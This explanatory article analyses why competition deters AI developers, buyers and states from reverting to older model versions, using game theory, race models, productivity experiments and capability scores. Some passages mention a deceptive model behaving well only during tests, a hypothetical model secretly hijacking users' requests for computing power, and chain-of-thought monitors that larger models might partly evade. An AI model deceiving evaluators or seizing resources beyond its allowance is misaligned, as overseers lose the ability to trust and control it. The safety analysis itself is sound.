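# Competitive pressure against reverting to less capable AI model versions

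## What going back to an older model means, and who would do it

Reversion, or rollback, means replacing an AI model in use with an earlier and usually less capable one. An AI developer, a firm that uses AI, an armed force or a government may want to revert when a newer model behaves badly, or when nobody can yet tell how it will behave. Competition discourages this because a party that reverts while its rivals keep their newest models may lose customers or military advantage to them, or fall behind in research. The prospect of that loss may be enough to make a party keep using a model it would otherwise withdraw.

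Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that write text and code and can carry out long tasks on a computer. A model's behavior depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. A version is one fixed set of these numbers. Developers make a new version by training an existing one further or by training another model from scratch. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models.

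### Why the older version may be the better understood one

A new version can usually do more than the old one, but it also does some things differently, and not always better. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The March version distinguished prime numbers from composite ones with 84 per cent accuracy, but the June version did so with only 51 per cent, partly because it responded less to instructions to reason step by step. GPT-3.5, a weaker OpenAI model, improved on the same task over the same period.

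Those models are long out of date, but the cause of such shifts remains. All of a model's abilities and habits depend on the same parameters, so training for one purpose can disturb unrelated behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) collects several cases. Fine-tuning (a short course of further training on selected examples) can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. Providers also change models without renaming them. Kirgis and colleagues, whose work Kaplan reviews, tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

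Time in use should make a model better understood, because tests before release will miss things. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for dealing with dangerous models already on the market, gives several reasons for this. Testing methods are new, and a model has too many possible uses to cover. Some faults appear only when a model interacts with other software or with people who mean harm. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Some harms build up slowly, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model than its developer foresaw. A version that has been in use for a year has a record, including a list of known failures, that a week-old release lacks.

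An older model's track record applies only to one exact version, so it is of little use if the provider has quietly changed the model offered under that name. It also applies only to particular settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice and varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan produced this fault on purpose, in a small model, and the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates cause it. Still, an operator who returns to an older model and turns off its reasoning to save money is no longer running the system that people tested.

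### Neighbouring acts

Withdrawal means taking a model out of use. A withdrawal is also a reversion if an older model, called the fallback model, takes over. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta shut down Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues cite both as evidence that shutdown is not an unusual response.

Sometimes an older model should not replace the new one, because the two are often closely related and may share the same fault. In one hypothetical incident in *Deployment corrections*, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power for a task of its own. The developer shuts it down and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether the earlier ones could do the same.

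Withholding means not releasing a finished model, so that the existing one stays in use. The developer forgoes much the same capability as in a reversion, but customers have not yet had it. A pause in training delays the next model and leaves the current one in use, so it doesn't weaken the developer's position in today's market. A developer can also keep the newest model but restrict it by limiting the number of requests, filtering the output or barring certain uses.

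An organization that reverts to an older model loses only what the newer model does better, which may be a lot or a little depending on the task and how far apart the models are. Switching AI off altogether is the extreme case, because it gives up everything the technology does. The two are easy to confuse in arguments about the losses from reverting.

### Four parties that could revert

A developer that serves a model to customers over the internet can replace it with an older one if its contracts allow, but risks losing business to other developers. It has this control only over models whose parameters it has not published. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models, whose parameters are public, from their whole scheme because a developer cannot recall copies that other people hold.

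The same developer also uses models for its own work, including research on the next model. It can decide about this internal deployment separately from what it offers customers. It could withdraw its newest model from the market but let its researchers keep using it, which would reduce its revenue. It could also keep selling the model but stop its researchers from using it. That would slow its research, and customers might notice nothing until the next model came out late.

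A firm, public agency or armed force that buys AI competes with others in its own field, not with AI developers. It can go back only if its supplier still offers the older version or if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines. It also knows less about a closed model than its developer does because, as Kaplan points out, buyers cannot inspect the model's internal workings and have to judge it by its answers. The supplier may also make the decision for the buyer by withdrawing the newest model, in which case the buyer's competitors lose it too only if they use the same supplier.

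Finally, a state could order every developer and user under its laws to revert. *Deployment corrections* describes another hypothetical incident that comes close to this, in which attackers use a leaked model to break through a company's safeguards and emergency meetings are held on whether other companies must also roll back their models. An order covering all domestic companies would stop one from profiting from another's caution. But it would not bind foreign developers, so the state would be reverting alone relative to them.

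### The alignment tax

Writers on AI safety have long discussed a similar disadvantage called the alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer AI system compared with the best available unsafe one. (A system is aligned, roughly, if it does what its makers and users intend.) According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term.

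In *aligning adds time*, a 2017 Alignment Forum essay, Yudkowsky imagines two projects with the same ideas and the same computing power. One is in a hurry but careful enough to have a better than one-in-four chance of success, and the other takes every shortcut. He claims that the careful project will normally need at least 50 per cent longer, or two years longer, whichever is less. He supports this with analogies from other engineering, such as the nearly faultless code that NASA wrote for some projects at a hundred times the cost per line, but offers no measurements. The analogies make it plausible that care takes time, but the figure of 50 per cent is a guess.

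LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* reports that Christiano distinguished between finding the will to bear the tax and doing research to reduce it.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the developer Anthropic, compared how models of different sizes performed with and without a long prompt made of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two programming tests, the small models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. On a test of language prediction, models of every size did slightly worse with it. The alignment tax was therefore slight, and large models sometimes improved. But a prompt is about the mildest safety measure there is, and the paper warns that stronger ones may reduce performance more.

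In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax into lost performance, development cost and delay before release. He proposed measuring lost performance by how much more computing a safer model needs at the time of use to match a less safe one. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better, it needs twice the computing, and the tax is 100 per cent. The same measure would also work for an older model, though on some tasks no number of attempts will bring it level with the newer one. The term is still used for lost performance in particular. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applies it to a model that handled multi-turn conversations less well because it had been trained to suit human preferences.

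Reversion resembles the alignment tax in that someone accepts a weaker system for the sake of safety. The main difference is timing. A developer incurs the alignment tax while building a system, and the more capable but unsafe system it gives up may never exist. A developer that reverts gives up a model it has already paid for, and one that users have already benefited from and may have built products on. Tay and Galactica were taken down within days, before much could depend on them, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to pull models that many other products rely on.

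Developers can also measure what they lose by going back to an older model, because both models exist, whereas Yudkowsky had to reason from rockets and operating systems. However, research can shrink the alignment tax over time, while an older model stays as it is. If rivals keep improving their models, the gap widens for as long as the reversion lasts.

### Absolute and relative loss

Leike observes that an alignment tax deters developers even without competition, because customers pay less for a weaker product. Competition adds a second deterrent because customers who care about the missing ability can get it elsewhere. Reverting to an older model causes the same two losses, which call for different remedies.

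Ice hockey is the standard example. When players could choose, they skated without helmets, yet in secret ballots they nearly always favoured a rule requiring them. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) gives the economist Thomas Schelling's explanation. A player without a helmet sees and hears a little better and may look more intimidating, which helps his team win. Once everyone goes without, no team has that advantage, but the players are still in more danger. EconPort's *Students / Subjects*, a lesson in game theory, quotes a player who said in 1969, "I don't because the other guys don't." He added that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets. The league began requiring helmets only in the 1979–80 season, and only for players who joined from then on.

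A player who wears a helmet suffers an absolute loss, because he sees and hears slightly less whether or not the other players wear one. He also suffers a relative loss, which is the games he loses because his opponents are bareheaded. The relative loss disappears when they wear helmets too.

For AI models the distinction can be exact. Let V(own, rivals) be what a party gets, safety aside, from its own model and those of its rivals, with N for the newest models and O for the older ones. Then:

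- absolute loss: A = V(N, N) − V(O, O)
- relative loss: R = V(O, O) − V(O, N)

A party that goes back alone moves from V(N, N) to V(O, N) and loses A + R. If everyone goes back, it loses A.

Now suppose that the gain in safety is worth S to this party. If S is greater than A + R, it should go back whatever its rivals do. If S is less than A, it should not go back even in company. An agreement or a binding rule changes the decision only when S lies in between. (This takes S to be the same in both cases. It will be smaller for a party that goes back alone if the danger comes partly from the models its rivals keep.)

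In hockey, A is close to zero because the odds of winning don't change if every player wears a helmet, which is why the players could be so relaxed about a rule. We cannot assume the same for AI. If every developer went back to an older model, customers everywhere would have a less capable tool, and no agreement between developers would restore what they had lost. An army is perhaps closer to the hockey player, to the extent that it values its models only as a means of beating another army.

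So the pressure against going back depends on the size of R, which may differ a lot between a developer with customers, a research team, a buyer and a state. Whether anyone can reduce that pressure depends on whether they can get rivals to go back together, and on whether A is small enough for the rivals to want to.

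## Theory: why a party that reverts alone may lose

O'Brien and colleagues describe several ways a developer can lose by pulling a model from the market. Products that other companies have built on the model may stop working. The developer earns nothing from the model during the outage, and its reputation suffers. Customers may move to a competitor because they have lost trust or need a service that works, and a long interruption makes this more likely. The developer may also face legal trouble if its contracts did not reserve the right to withdraw the model.

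A fallback model reduces most of these losses. O'Brien and colleagues recommend offering one, especially where safety depends on the service, along with refunds or credit. They also advise developers to include emergency exceptions in any promise of uninterrupted service. But the older model may not work as a substitute. If it accepts less text at a time, a customer's program that sends it long documents will fail outright.

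Of these losses, only the loss of customers benefits rivals. O'Brien and colleagues fear that less cautious firms will profit from a rival's rollback "until and unless a high-profile incident occurs". They add that open-weight models may soon reach the capability level that prompted the withdrawal, in which case the withdrawal will have prevented less harm. They do not quantify any of these losses or say what could be done about the lost customers.

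### A game with two firms

An invented example shows when competition changes the decision. Two firms each run a new model that may be dangerous, and each could revert to an older one. A firm earns 10 when the two models are equally good. If it reverts, it takes an absolute loss of a = 1. If it reverts alone, it also takes a relative loss of s = 4 because customers move to its rival. Each new model in use causes each firm an expected harm of h = 3, for instance through accidents that turn the public against the whole industry.

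The table gives the first firm's result and then its rival's.

| | Rival keeps new model | Rival goes back |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps new model | 4, 4 | 11, 2 |
| First firm goes back | 2, 11 | 9, 9 |

If both firms keep their new models, each firm suffers a harm of 3 from each model and ends with 10 − 6 = 4. A firm that reverts alone loses 1 by reverting, 4 to its rival, and 3 from the harm its rival's model still does, which leaves 10 − 1 − 4 − 3 = 2. The rival ends with 10 + 4 − 3 = 11. If both revert, each ends with 10 − 1 = 9.

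A firm does better by keeping the new model, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 2 if the rival keeps it too, and 11 instead of 9 if the rival reverts. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms keep the new model and get 4 each, though they would get 9 each if both reverted.

The same comparisons work for any values:

- If the rival keeps its new model, going back gives 10 − a − s − h and keeping gives 10 − 2h. Going back is better if h > a + s.
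- If the rival has gone back, going back gives 10 − a and keeping gives 10 + s − h. The condition is again h > a + s.
- Both firms prefer going back together to carrying on together if 10 − a > 10 − 2h, that is, if 2h > a.

With a = 1 and s = 4, a firm should go back alone only if h is above 5, but both firms gain from going back together if h is above 0.5. Between these values the firms have a coordination problem, because each would gain if both went back but neither will do so alone.

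Losing customers is only part of the reason a firm may not revert alone. A firm also ignores the harm its model does to its rival. If no customers moved (s = 0), the threshold for reverting alone would fall from 5 to 1. If customers still moved but each firm counted its rival's harm as its own, the threshold would fall to 2.5. Only both changes together would lower it to 0.5. Extra rivals widen the range of dangers in which firms would gain by reverting together but not alone. With n firms, joint reversion is worthwhile for the group if nh > a, so its threshold falls as n rises, while the threshold for reverting alone stays the same.

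### When the firms disagree about the danger

Nobody knows h, so each firm acts on its own estimate. The estimates can differ widely, say 1 and 4, and both firms will still welcome a joint reversion as long as both estimates are above 0.5. But if the second firm thinks h is only 0.4, it expects 9.2 if both carry on and 9 if both revert, so it will refuse even an agreement that it knows the other firm would keep.

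Now suppose the first firm is very worried and puts h at 6. It reverts alone, because it expects −1 if it reverts and −2 if it doesn't. Its rival, which still puts h at 0.4, expects 13.6. The less worried firm is now the one running the dangerous model, and it has more customers than before. If the harm grows with the number of users, reverting alone does less good than the table suggests.

A firm may also trust its own model and distrust its rival's. For example, a firm that expects a harm of 0.5 from its own model and 5 from its rival's would sign an agreement that both revert, because the total harm avoided, 5.5, is more than a. But it would not revert alone, because that would avoid only 0.5, which is far less than a + s. Every developer could easily come to think this way, because each knows its own precautions best.

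### When one model is enough to do the damage

In the table, harm adds up, so two dangerous models do twice as much as one. That seems right for ordinary faults, but a catastrophe might need only one model to get out of control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concerns disasters that would strike all the players in a race alike. Because the same risk appears in every player's payoff, it does not affect any player's decision about when to deploy, however large the catastrophe.

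The two-firm game can reproduce this if both firms suffer a harm of 6 whenever at least one of them runs a new model. A firm that goes back while its rival keeps the new model then gets 5 − 6 = −1, compared with 4 if it keeps the new model too. Raising the harm doesn't change this preference, because the firm suffers the harm either way. But if the rival has gone back, keeping the new model brings 14 − 6 = 8 and going back brings 9. Each firm therefore wants to do what the other does. This is a much easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma, because each firm only needs to be confident that the other will go back, and neither has a reason to cheat once both have done so.

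So how hard it is to get firms to revert together depends on how the danger works as well as how large it is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that if even the losing side's AI could bring disaster, a pause by both sides is the only stable outcome for a range of high risk levels. Similarly, in the original table, the firms revert without any agreement when h is above 5.

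*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the dilemma on other grounds. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) It accepts that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they underrate the dangers of racing and may overrate the benefits of winning. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the two sides do not choose independently, and holding back could make opponents less likely to race. In the first table, suppose that the rival would carry on if the first firm did, but might revert if the first firm reverted. Reverting first is then the better choice if the chance that the rival follows is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

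That figure is modest, but the rival needs a reason to follow, since it gets 11 by not following and 9 by following. One possible reason is new information. O'Brien and colleagues note that some dangers may be common to models throughout the industry, and ask whether a developer that finds one should have to tell the others. If a developer reverted and published its reasons, the rival might raise its own estimate of h, but it would follow voluntarily only if that estimate rose above 5.

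### Models of the race to build advanced AI

The published models mostly concern how much safety or speed to aim for before a system exists, a decision that comes earlier than whether to revert. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be enormously powerful, and each can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The paper derives the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

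A case with two teams shows how the race reduces safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives each firm a capability, the speed at which it could develop the technology without precautions. Precautions slow it down. Firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, and "enmity" measures how much they mind the rival winning. Let p be the probability that a team's AI is safe, and suppose that achieving it reduces the team's speed by p units. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe victory 1 − e, where e is the enmity. One team leads by Δ, and both teams know it.

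If the leader chooses safety p, the other team can overtake it by choosing just under p − Δ. Winning this way is worth about p − Δ to that team and losing is worth p(1 − e), so it will overtake if p is above Δ/e. The leader must therefore keep its safety at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the winning AI has only a 40 per cent chance of being safe. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can choose complete safety and still stay ahead.

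This helps to explain why the danger in *Racing to the precipice* rises with enmity and with the number of teams, since the runner-up is likely to be close behind when there are many teams. Both effects are strongest when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other, because a leader that knows its lead is narrow can tell how much safety it must give up to stay ahead.

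How much a developer loses by reverting depends on its lead. If its older model is still as good as its rival's newest, it can revert and give customers little reason to leave, so s is close to zero. A developer that is level with its rival would give customers a reason to leave by reverting. The capability lag between a firm's own two versions matters less than how the older one compares with the other models customers could buy.

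Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, reach a similar result with a model in which a government or other body sets the price of computing power for the competitors. If it subsidizes one of them heavily enough, that competitor can afford both to win and to be safe, and there is no upper limit to the safety it may reach. Making computing cheaper for everybody can instead reduce safety, if the effort needed to keep a system safe rises steeply enough as the system improves. A subsidized leader could also afford to go back to an older model, but only because the subsidy had already ensured that it would win.

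In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning applies in the case where one model does all the damage.

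In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the outlook is better for a firm that moves first. If one company can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may be better off. In the two-firm game, one firm's reversion doesn't encourage the other to revert, because the threshold of 5 is the same whatever the rival has done. The results probably differ because a racer needs less speed to beat a slow opponent, whereas a firm whose rival has reverted can win customers with the model it already has. A developer that reverts may therefore not see its competitors follow, even if they would respond to a slower pace by slowing down.

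Even in a race, rivals may respond only weakly when one developer slows down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each may use for research would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1 per cent. If only one developer keeps to the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

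Gan also calculates how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule comes from each of the two forces in the two-firm game, the contest for customers or prizes and each party's neglect of the harm it does to others. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap, but the result depends on which force is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if it is 25 per cent.

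The 18 months and the 75 per cent are illustrative judgments that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also does not measure how strongly developers respond to competition. The paper assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever value would make them do so. Other reasons for such haste, such as overconfidence about safety, would therefore appear in the results as competition.

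### What changes when the model is already in use

Gan separates the danger of using a model of a given capability from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. The calibration gives them equal weight. Reverting addresses only the first danger, and does so fully only if the developer also stops using the new model internally. If every developer reverted but kept training, the second danger would remain.

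The race models also assume a single winner, with no second chance for the other teams. A developer that reverts for a month can repair its newer model, release it again and try to win back its customers. Its loss relative to rivals depends on how long the reversion lasts and how readily customers move in each direction. The race models therefore probably overstate the market losses from a short reversion. They fit better when a developer withdraws the new model from its own researchers, because research time lost to a rival may be harder to win back than customers.

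A racing team can reduce its precautions by small amounts until it is just ahead. Reversion happens in large steps, because a developer can go back only to versions that exist. A developer with a modest lead could lose a little capability and stay ahead, but if its last acceptable model is a year old, it must give up a year of progress. O'Brien and colleagues' milder measures, such as limits on particular uses, might set such a developer back less.

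The effect of additional rivals applies only partly here. A single competitor with a good enough model and spare computing power can take all the customers who want to leave, so a fifth or sixth competitor may add little to s. Each additional competitor does, however, increase the number of firms that must agree to a joint reversion.

Knowledge about rivals probably has a different effect as well. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, it is dangerous because it shows a leader how much safety it must sacrifice. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two results are compatible, because knowing a rival's strength intensifies a race that nobody is trying to restrain, while firms that want to hold back together need to see each other doing so. A public return to an older model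 is fairly easy to see, since customers can compare the answers. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell which model a developer's own staff are using.

### A firm that gains by keeping the old model

In all these models, much of the danger falls on others. A danger that falls mainly on the user is a better deterrent. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions the argument that states have seldom used biological weapons partly because the weapons are likely to infect the side that uses them. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) describes a commercial case in which a firm that buys AI may do better with an older system even if no other firm does the same.

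A more capable system does more useful work, but to get the benefit a firm often has to let it read more data and act on its own in more places. If the firm's access controls have not kept up, a break-in then does more damage. Choi writes the firm's profit as

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the system's capability, α is how widely the firm uses it, and μ is how well the firm has organized its work around AI. The term α²/2 is the growing difficulty of fitting AI into more of the business. The firm spends d on defence, α/(α + d) is the probability of a break-in, and λ measures how much a break-in costs.

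The firm chooses d and α to maximize profit. When λθ is above 1, defence is worth paying for, and the best spending is d = α(√(λθ) − 1). The best extent of use is then α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), which gives a profit of α²/2. Useful work grows in proportion to θ, while the burden of security grows with √θ, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. So if λ is above 1, profit falls as capability rises, reaches its lowest point at θ = λ, and then recovers.

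Choi considers a choice between an old system with a capability of 0.5 and a new one with a capability of 2. The values of λ come from IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach in 2024, which ranged across these industries from $3.48 million in retail to $9.77 million in healthcare.

| Industry | λ | Profit with old system | Profit with new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.30 | 3.42 |
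| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 |

Retailers and industrial firms should adopt the new system, while banks and hospitals should keep the old one. The order of the industries is more meaningful than the exact dividing line, which depends on Choi's choice to set the average breach cost across industries to 1. The whole effect also depends on the assumption that more capable systems get wider access. Choi cites surveys in which most organizations give AI more privileges than it needs, but no data set records whether privileges grow with capability.

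Choi considers whether a firm should adopt a new system. A firm that has already adopted one faces the same comparison, plus the cost of switching back. But the old system's advantage does not last if the technology keeps improving. By Choi's formula, the financial firm would want a new system once capability passed about 2.2, and the healthcare firm once it passed 4.5, nine times that of its old system. Better access controls would lower these thresholds, and a firm that reduced λ to 1 would have no reason of this kind to refuse an upgrade.

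The model does not include competitors. In a footnote, Choi concedes that if rivals improve their controls and adopt the new systems, a firm may have to follow even though the older system would otherwise be worth more to it. On the table's figures, the financial firm gains only 0.07 by keeping its old system, so it would switch if keeping it meant losing more than 4 per cent of its profit to competitors. The healthcare firm could lose more than half its profit to competitors before the new system became the better choice.

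## Experiments: how much work is lost with an older model

The two-firm game used an invented number for the absolute loss from going back. Experiments can roughly estimate that loss for office work. The economist Ali Merali has twice given professionals AI models of different strengths, paid them for their output, and recorded how quickly and how well they worked.

### Paid work with stronger and weaker models

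*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 professional translators translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each did one text unaided and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 language models, which Merali assigned at random. Each translator earned $10 for the job, plus $2 for every text that three experienced translators rated at least 6 out of 7 on average.

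A text took ten minutes on average without AI and just under seven with it. Merali found that models helped more if they had more training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Ten times as much compute cut the time by 12.3 per cent and raised the grade by a quarter of a point. Earnings per minute, which reflect both time and grade, rose by 16.1 per cent.

Translators who were faster than the median when working unaided saved only 4.9 per cent of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while slower ones saved 21.1 per cent. An agency with fast translators would therefore lose little by going back to a weaker model. Merali estimates that even a model with roughly a tenth of the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest in the study, would give 73 per cent of Sonnet's productivity gain, and one with a hundredth would give 55 per cent.

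In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) used a similar design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, which included revising a report and preparing slides, took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work, or $30 if an expert in their field graded it at least 5 out of 7. Having any AI model raised basic pay per minute from $0.69 to $1.24, or by 81 per cent, and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9.

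This time Merali also compared the models by release date. Each year of model progress reduced the time for a task by about 8 per cent. A worker who went back a year would therefore need about 9 per cent longer, or a little over two minutes more on a typical task. That is far less than the loss from giving up AI altogether. If a worker with AI does 81 per cent more than one without, a worker using a model one year older would still do about 67 per cent more.

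The 8 per cent figure may be too high, because Merali's trend line includes the workers without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. These workers were slower than the rest, which probably makes the line steeper than one based on models alone. But the figure may also be too low, because participants could only exchange text with a model in a chat window, with little access to other tools. That held back the newer models most, if they are better at using tools.

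The loss looks larger when measured in pay. Pay per minute, including bonuses, rose by 3.7 cents for each month of progress, so going back a year would lower pay by about 44 cents a minute, a quarter of what the workers with AI earned. Merali attributes the rise mainly to faster work, which is hard to reconcile with a time saving of 8 per cent. Perhaps a few people who finished very quickly raised the average pay per minute but had less effect on the estimate of time saved, which uses the logarithm of time. The 8 per cent figure seems the safer estimate for a typical worker.

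A year of progress cut the time spent on analysis and writing tasks by 10.7 per cent. For tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the saving was 4.8 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

The quality of the finished work did not depend on which model people used. On the analysis and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.5 out of 7, and people with AI averaged about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong. Merali also had experts grade the answers the models produced on their own. Their scores rose by half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. People improved the weak models' drafts, which had earned about 3.5, but made the strong models' drafts worse.

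What a firm loses by going back to an older model depends on how it uses the model. A firm whose employees rework everything, as Merali's participants did, would lose some time but no quality, while a firm that sends out the model's answers unedited would lose quality as well. Training compute grew about sixfold a year in Merali's sample, so the loss in quality would be about 0.4 points for each year the firm goes back.

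### How many months back is one version?

Merali's estimate is for a year of progress, but a developer goes back by whole versions, and these come out at irregular intervals. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, makes it possible to convert one into the other. It combines the results of many tests into a single score, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, stands at 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. The capability lag between two versions is therefore

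lag in months = 12 × (newer score − older score) / 14

In Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 161.59 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scores 157.73. The gap of 3.86 points equals 3.3 months of progress. The table shows the same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and for longer steps back.

| Step back | Gap in points | Lag in months | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
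| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.5 | 2.39 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 4.5 | 11.62 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5 | 11.06 | 9.5 | 11.0 |

If the index rose by 15 points a year instead of 14, the lags would be about 7 per cent shorter. Uncertainty in the scores matters much more, at least for a step back of a single version. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.91 to 164.69, a range equal to five months of progress, and overlaps the interval for Opus 4.8. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the lag between these versions could be anything from about a week to six months. The lags for longer steps in the table are more reliable because the score gaps are large compared with the errors.

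At 8 per cent a year, a lag of 3.3 months would add about 2 per cent to the time for one of Merali's office tasks, or a little over half a minute. A lag of ten months would add about 7 per cent. These figures may be too low, because progress was slower for part of the period that Merali's models cover. The best score on the index rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If the time saved grows in proportion to the index, a year of progress at today's rate would cut task time by about 11 per cent.

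The same scores show where a developer would stand against competitors after reverting to an older model. Opus 5 is about level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 161.06. Opus 4.8 is 2.9 months behind it and about level with Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The scores don't measure how many customers would leave over a gap of that size.

### Why long tasks may lose more

A lag in months is an average over many tests, so a particular firm may lose much more or much less. Some firms may even gain. For example, a firm that needed to recognise prime numbers would have gained by going back to the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

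The amount of work lost also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a newer model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and an older one 98 per cent, and neither can recover from a mistake. On a task of ten steps, the newer model succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the older one 82 per cent. On a task of a hundred steps, the figures are 37 and 13 per cent. A user might hardly notice the difference in a short exchange but find that only the newer model is worth using for a long task.

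METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this ability as a time horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* uses the logarithm of these horizons because it rises in roughly a straight line over time. The horizon itself therefore grows by a constant factor in each period, and going back to an older model divides it. An office worker would lose half a minute from a lag of 3.3 months, but if the horizon doubled every four months, the same lag would reduce a horizon of eight hours to about four and a half.

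Merali's results seem to conflict with this, since progress in models saved less time on tasks with several steps, but the participants carried out most of those steps themselves because the models could only give advice in a chat window. Merali warns that the design may understate what current models can do on such tasks, and none of the tasks took much more than an hour. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a firm would lose with an older model if it lets the model work alone for a day. Such a firm might limit the loss by dividing the work into pieces short enough for the older model, but somebody would then have to check each piece.

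### Making up for a weaker model with more computing

An operator can recover part of the loss by letting a weaker model reason for longer. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The written working also helps with safety, because another program, called a monitor, can check it for signs of cheating or deception.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 tests of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. In some of them, researchers change one thing about a task and check whether the monitor can tell from the model's written reasoning why its behaviour changed. Reading the reasoning was much more effective than looking only at actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

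OpenAI then trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times the initial training compute of the smallest, and gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and coding. In general, a smaller model thinking for longer could do about as well as a larger one thinking briefly, and a monitor could predict the smaller model's behaviour better. One possible reason is that a larger model does more calculation for each word it writes, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text.

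With this choice, the operator pays for more computing and may have to accept slightly weaker results, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. For example, if a smaller model costs a fifth as much per word but needs ten times as many words, the bill doubles. The answer may also take longer, which OpenAI left out of its comparison. The delay hardly matters to a bank checking contracts overnight, but a company that answers questions while customers wait might lose those customers.

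This trade is a limited way of coping with a reversion, because it works against a larger model that thinks only briefly. If a rival also lets its newest model think for longer, the smaller one may not keep up. Older models also differ from newer ones in more than size. OpenAI's models shared the same methods and further training, whereas versions from different years differ in those as well. Merali attributes 44 per cent of the yearly time saving to improvements of this kind and the rest to compute, although the split is very uncertain. OpenAI also trained each size only once, and one of the models did not fit the pattern.

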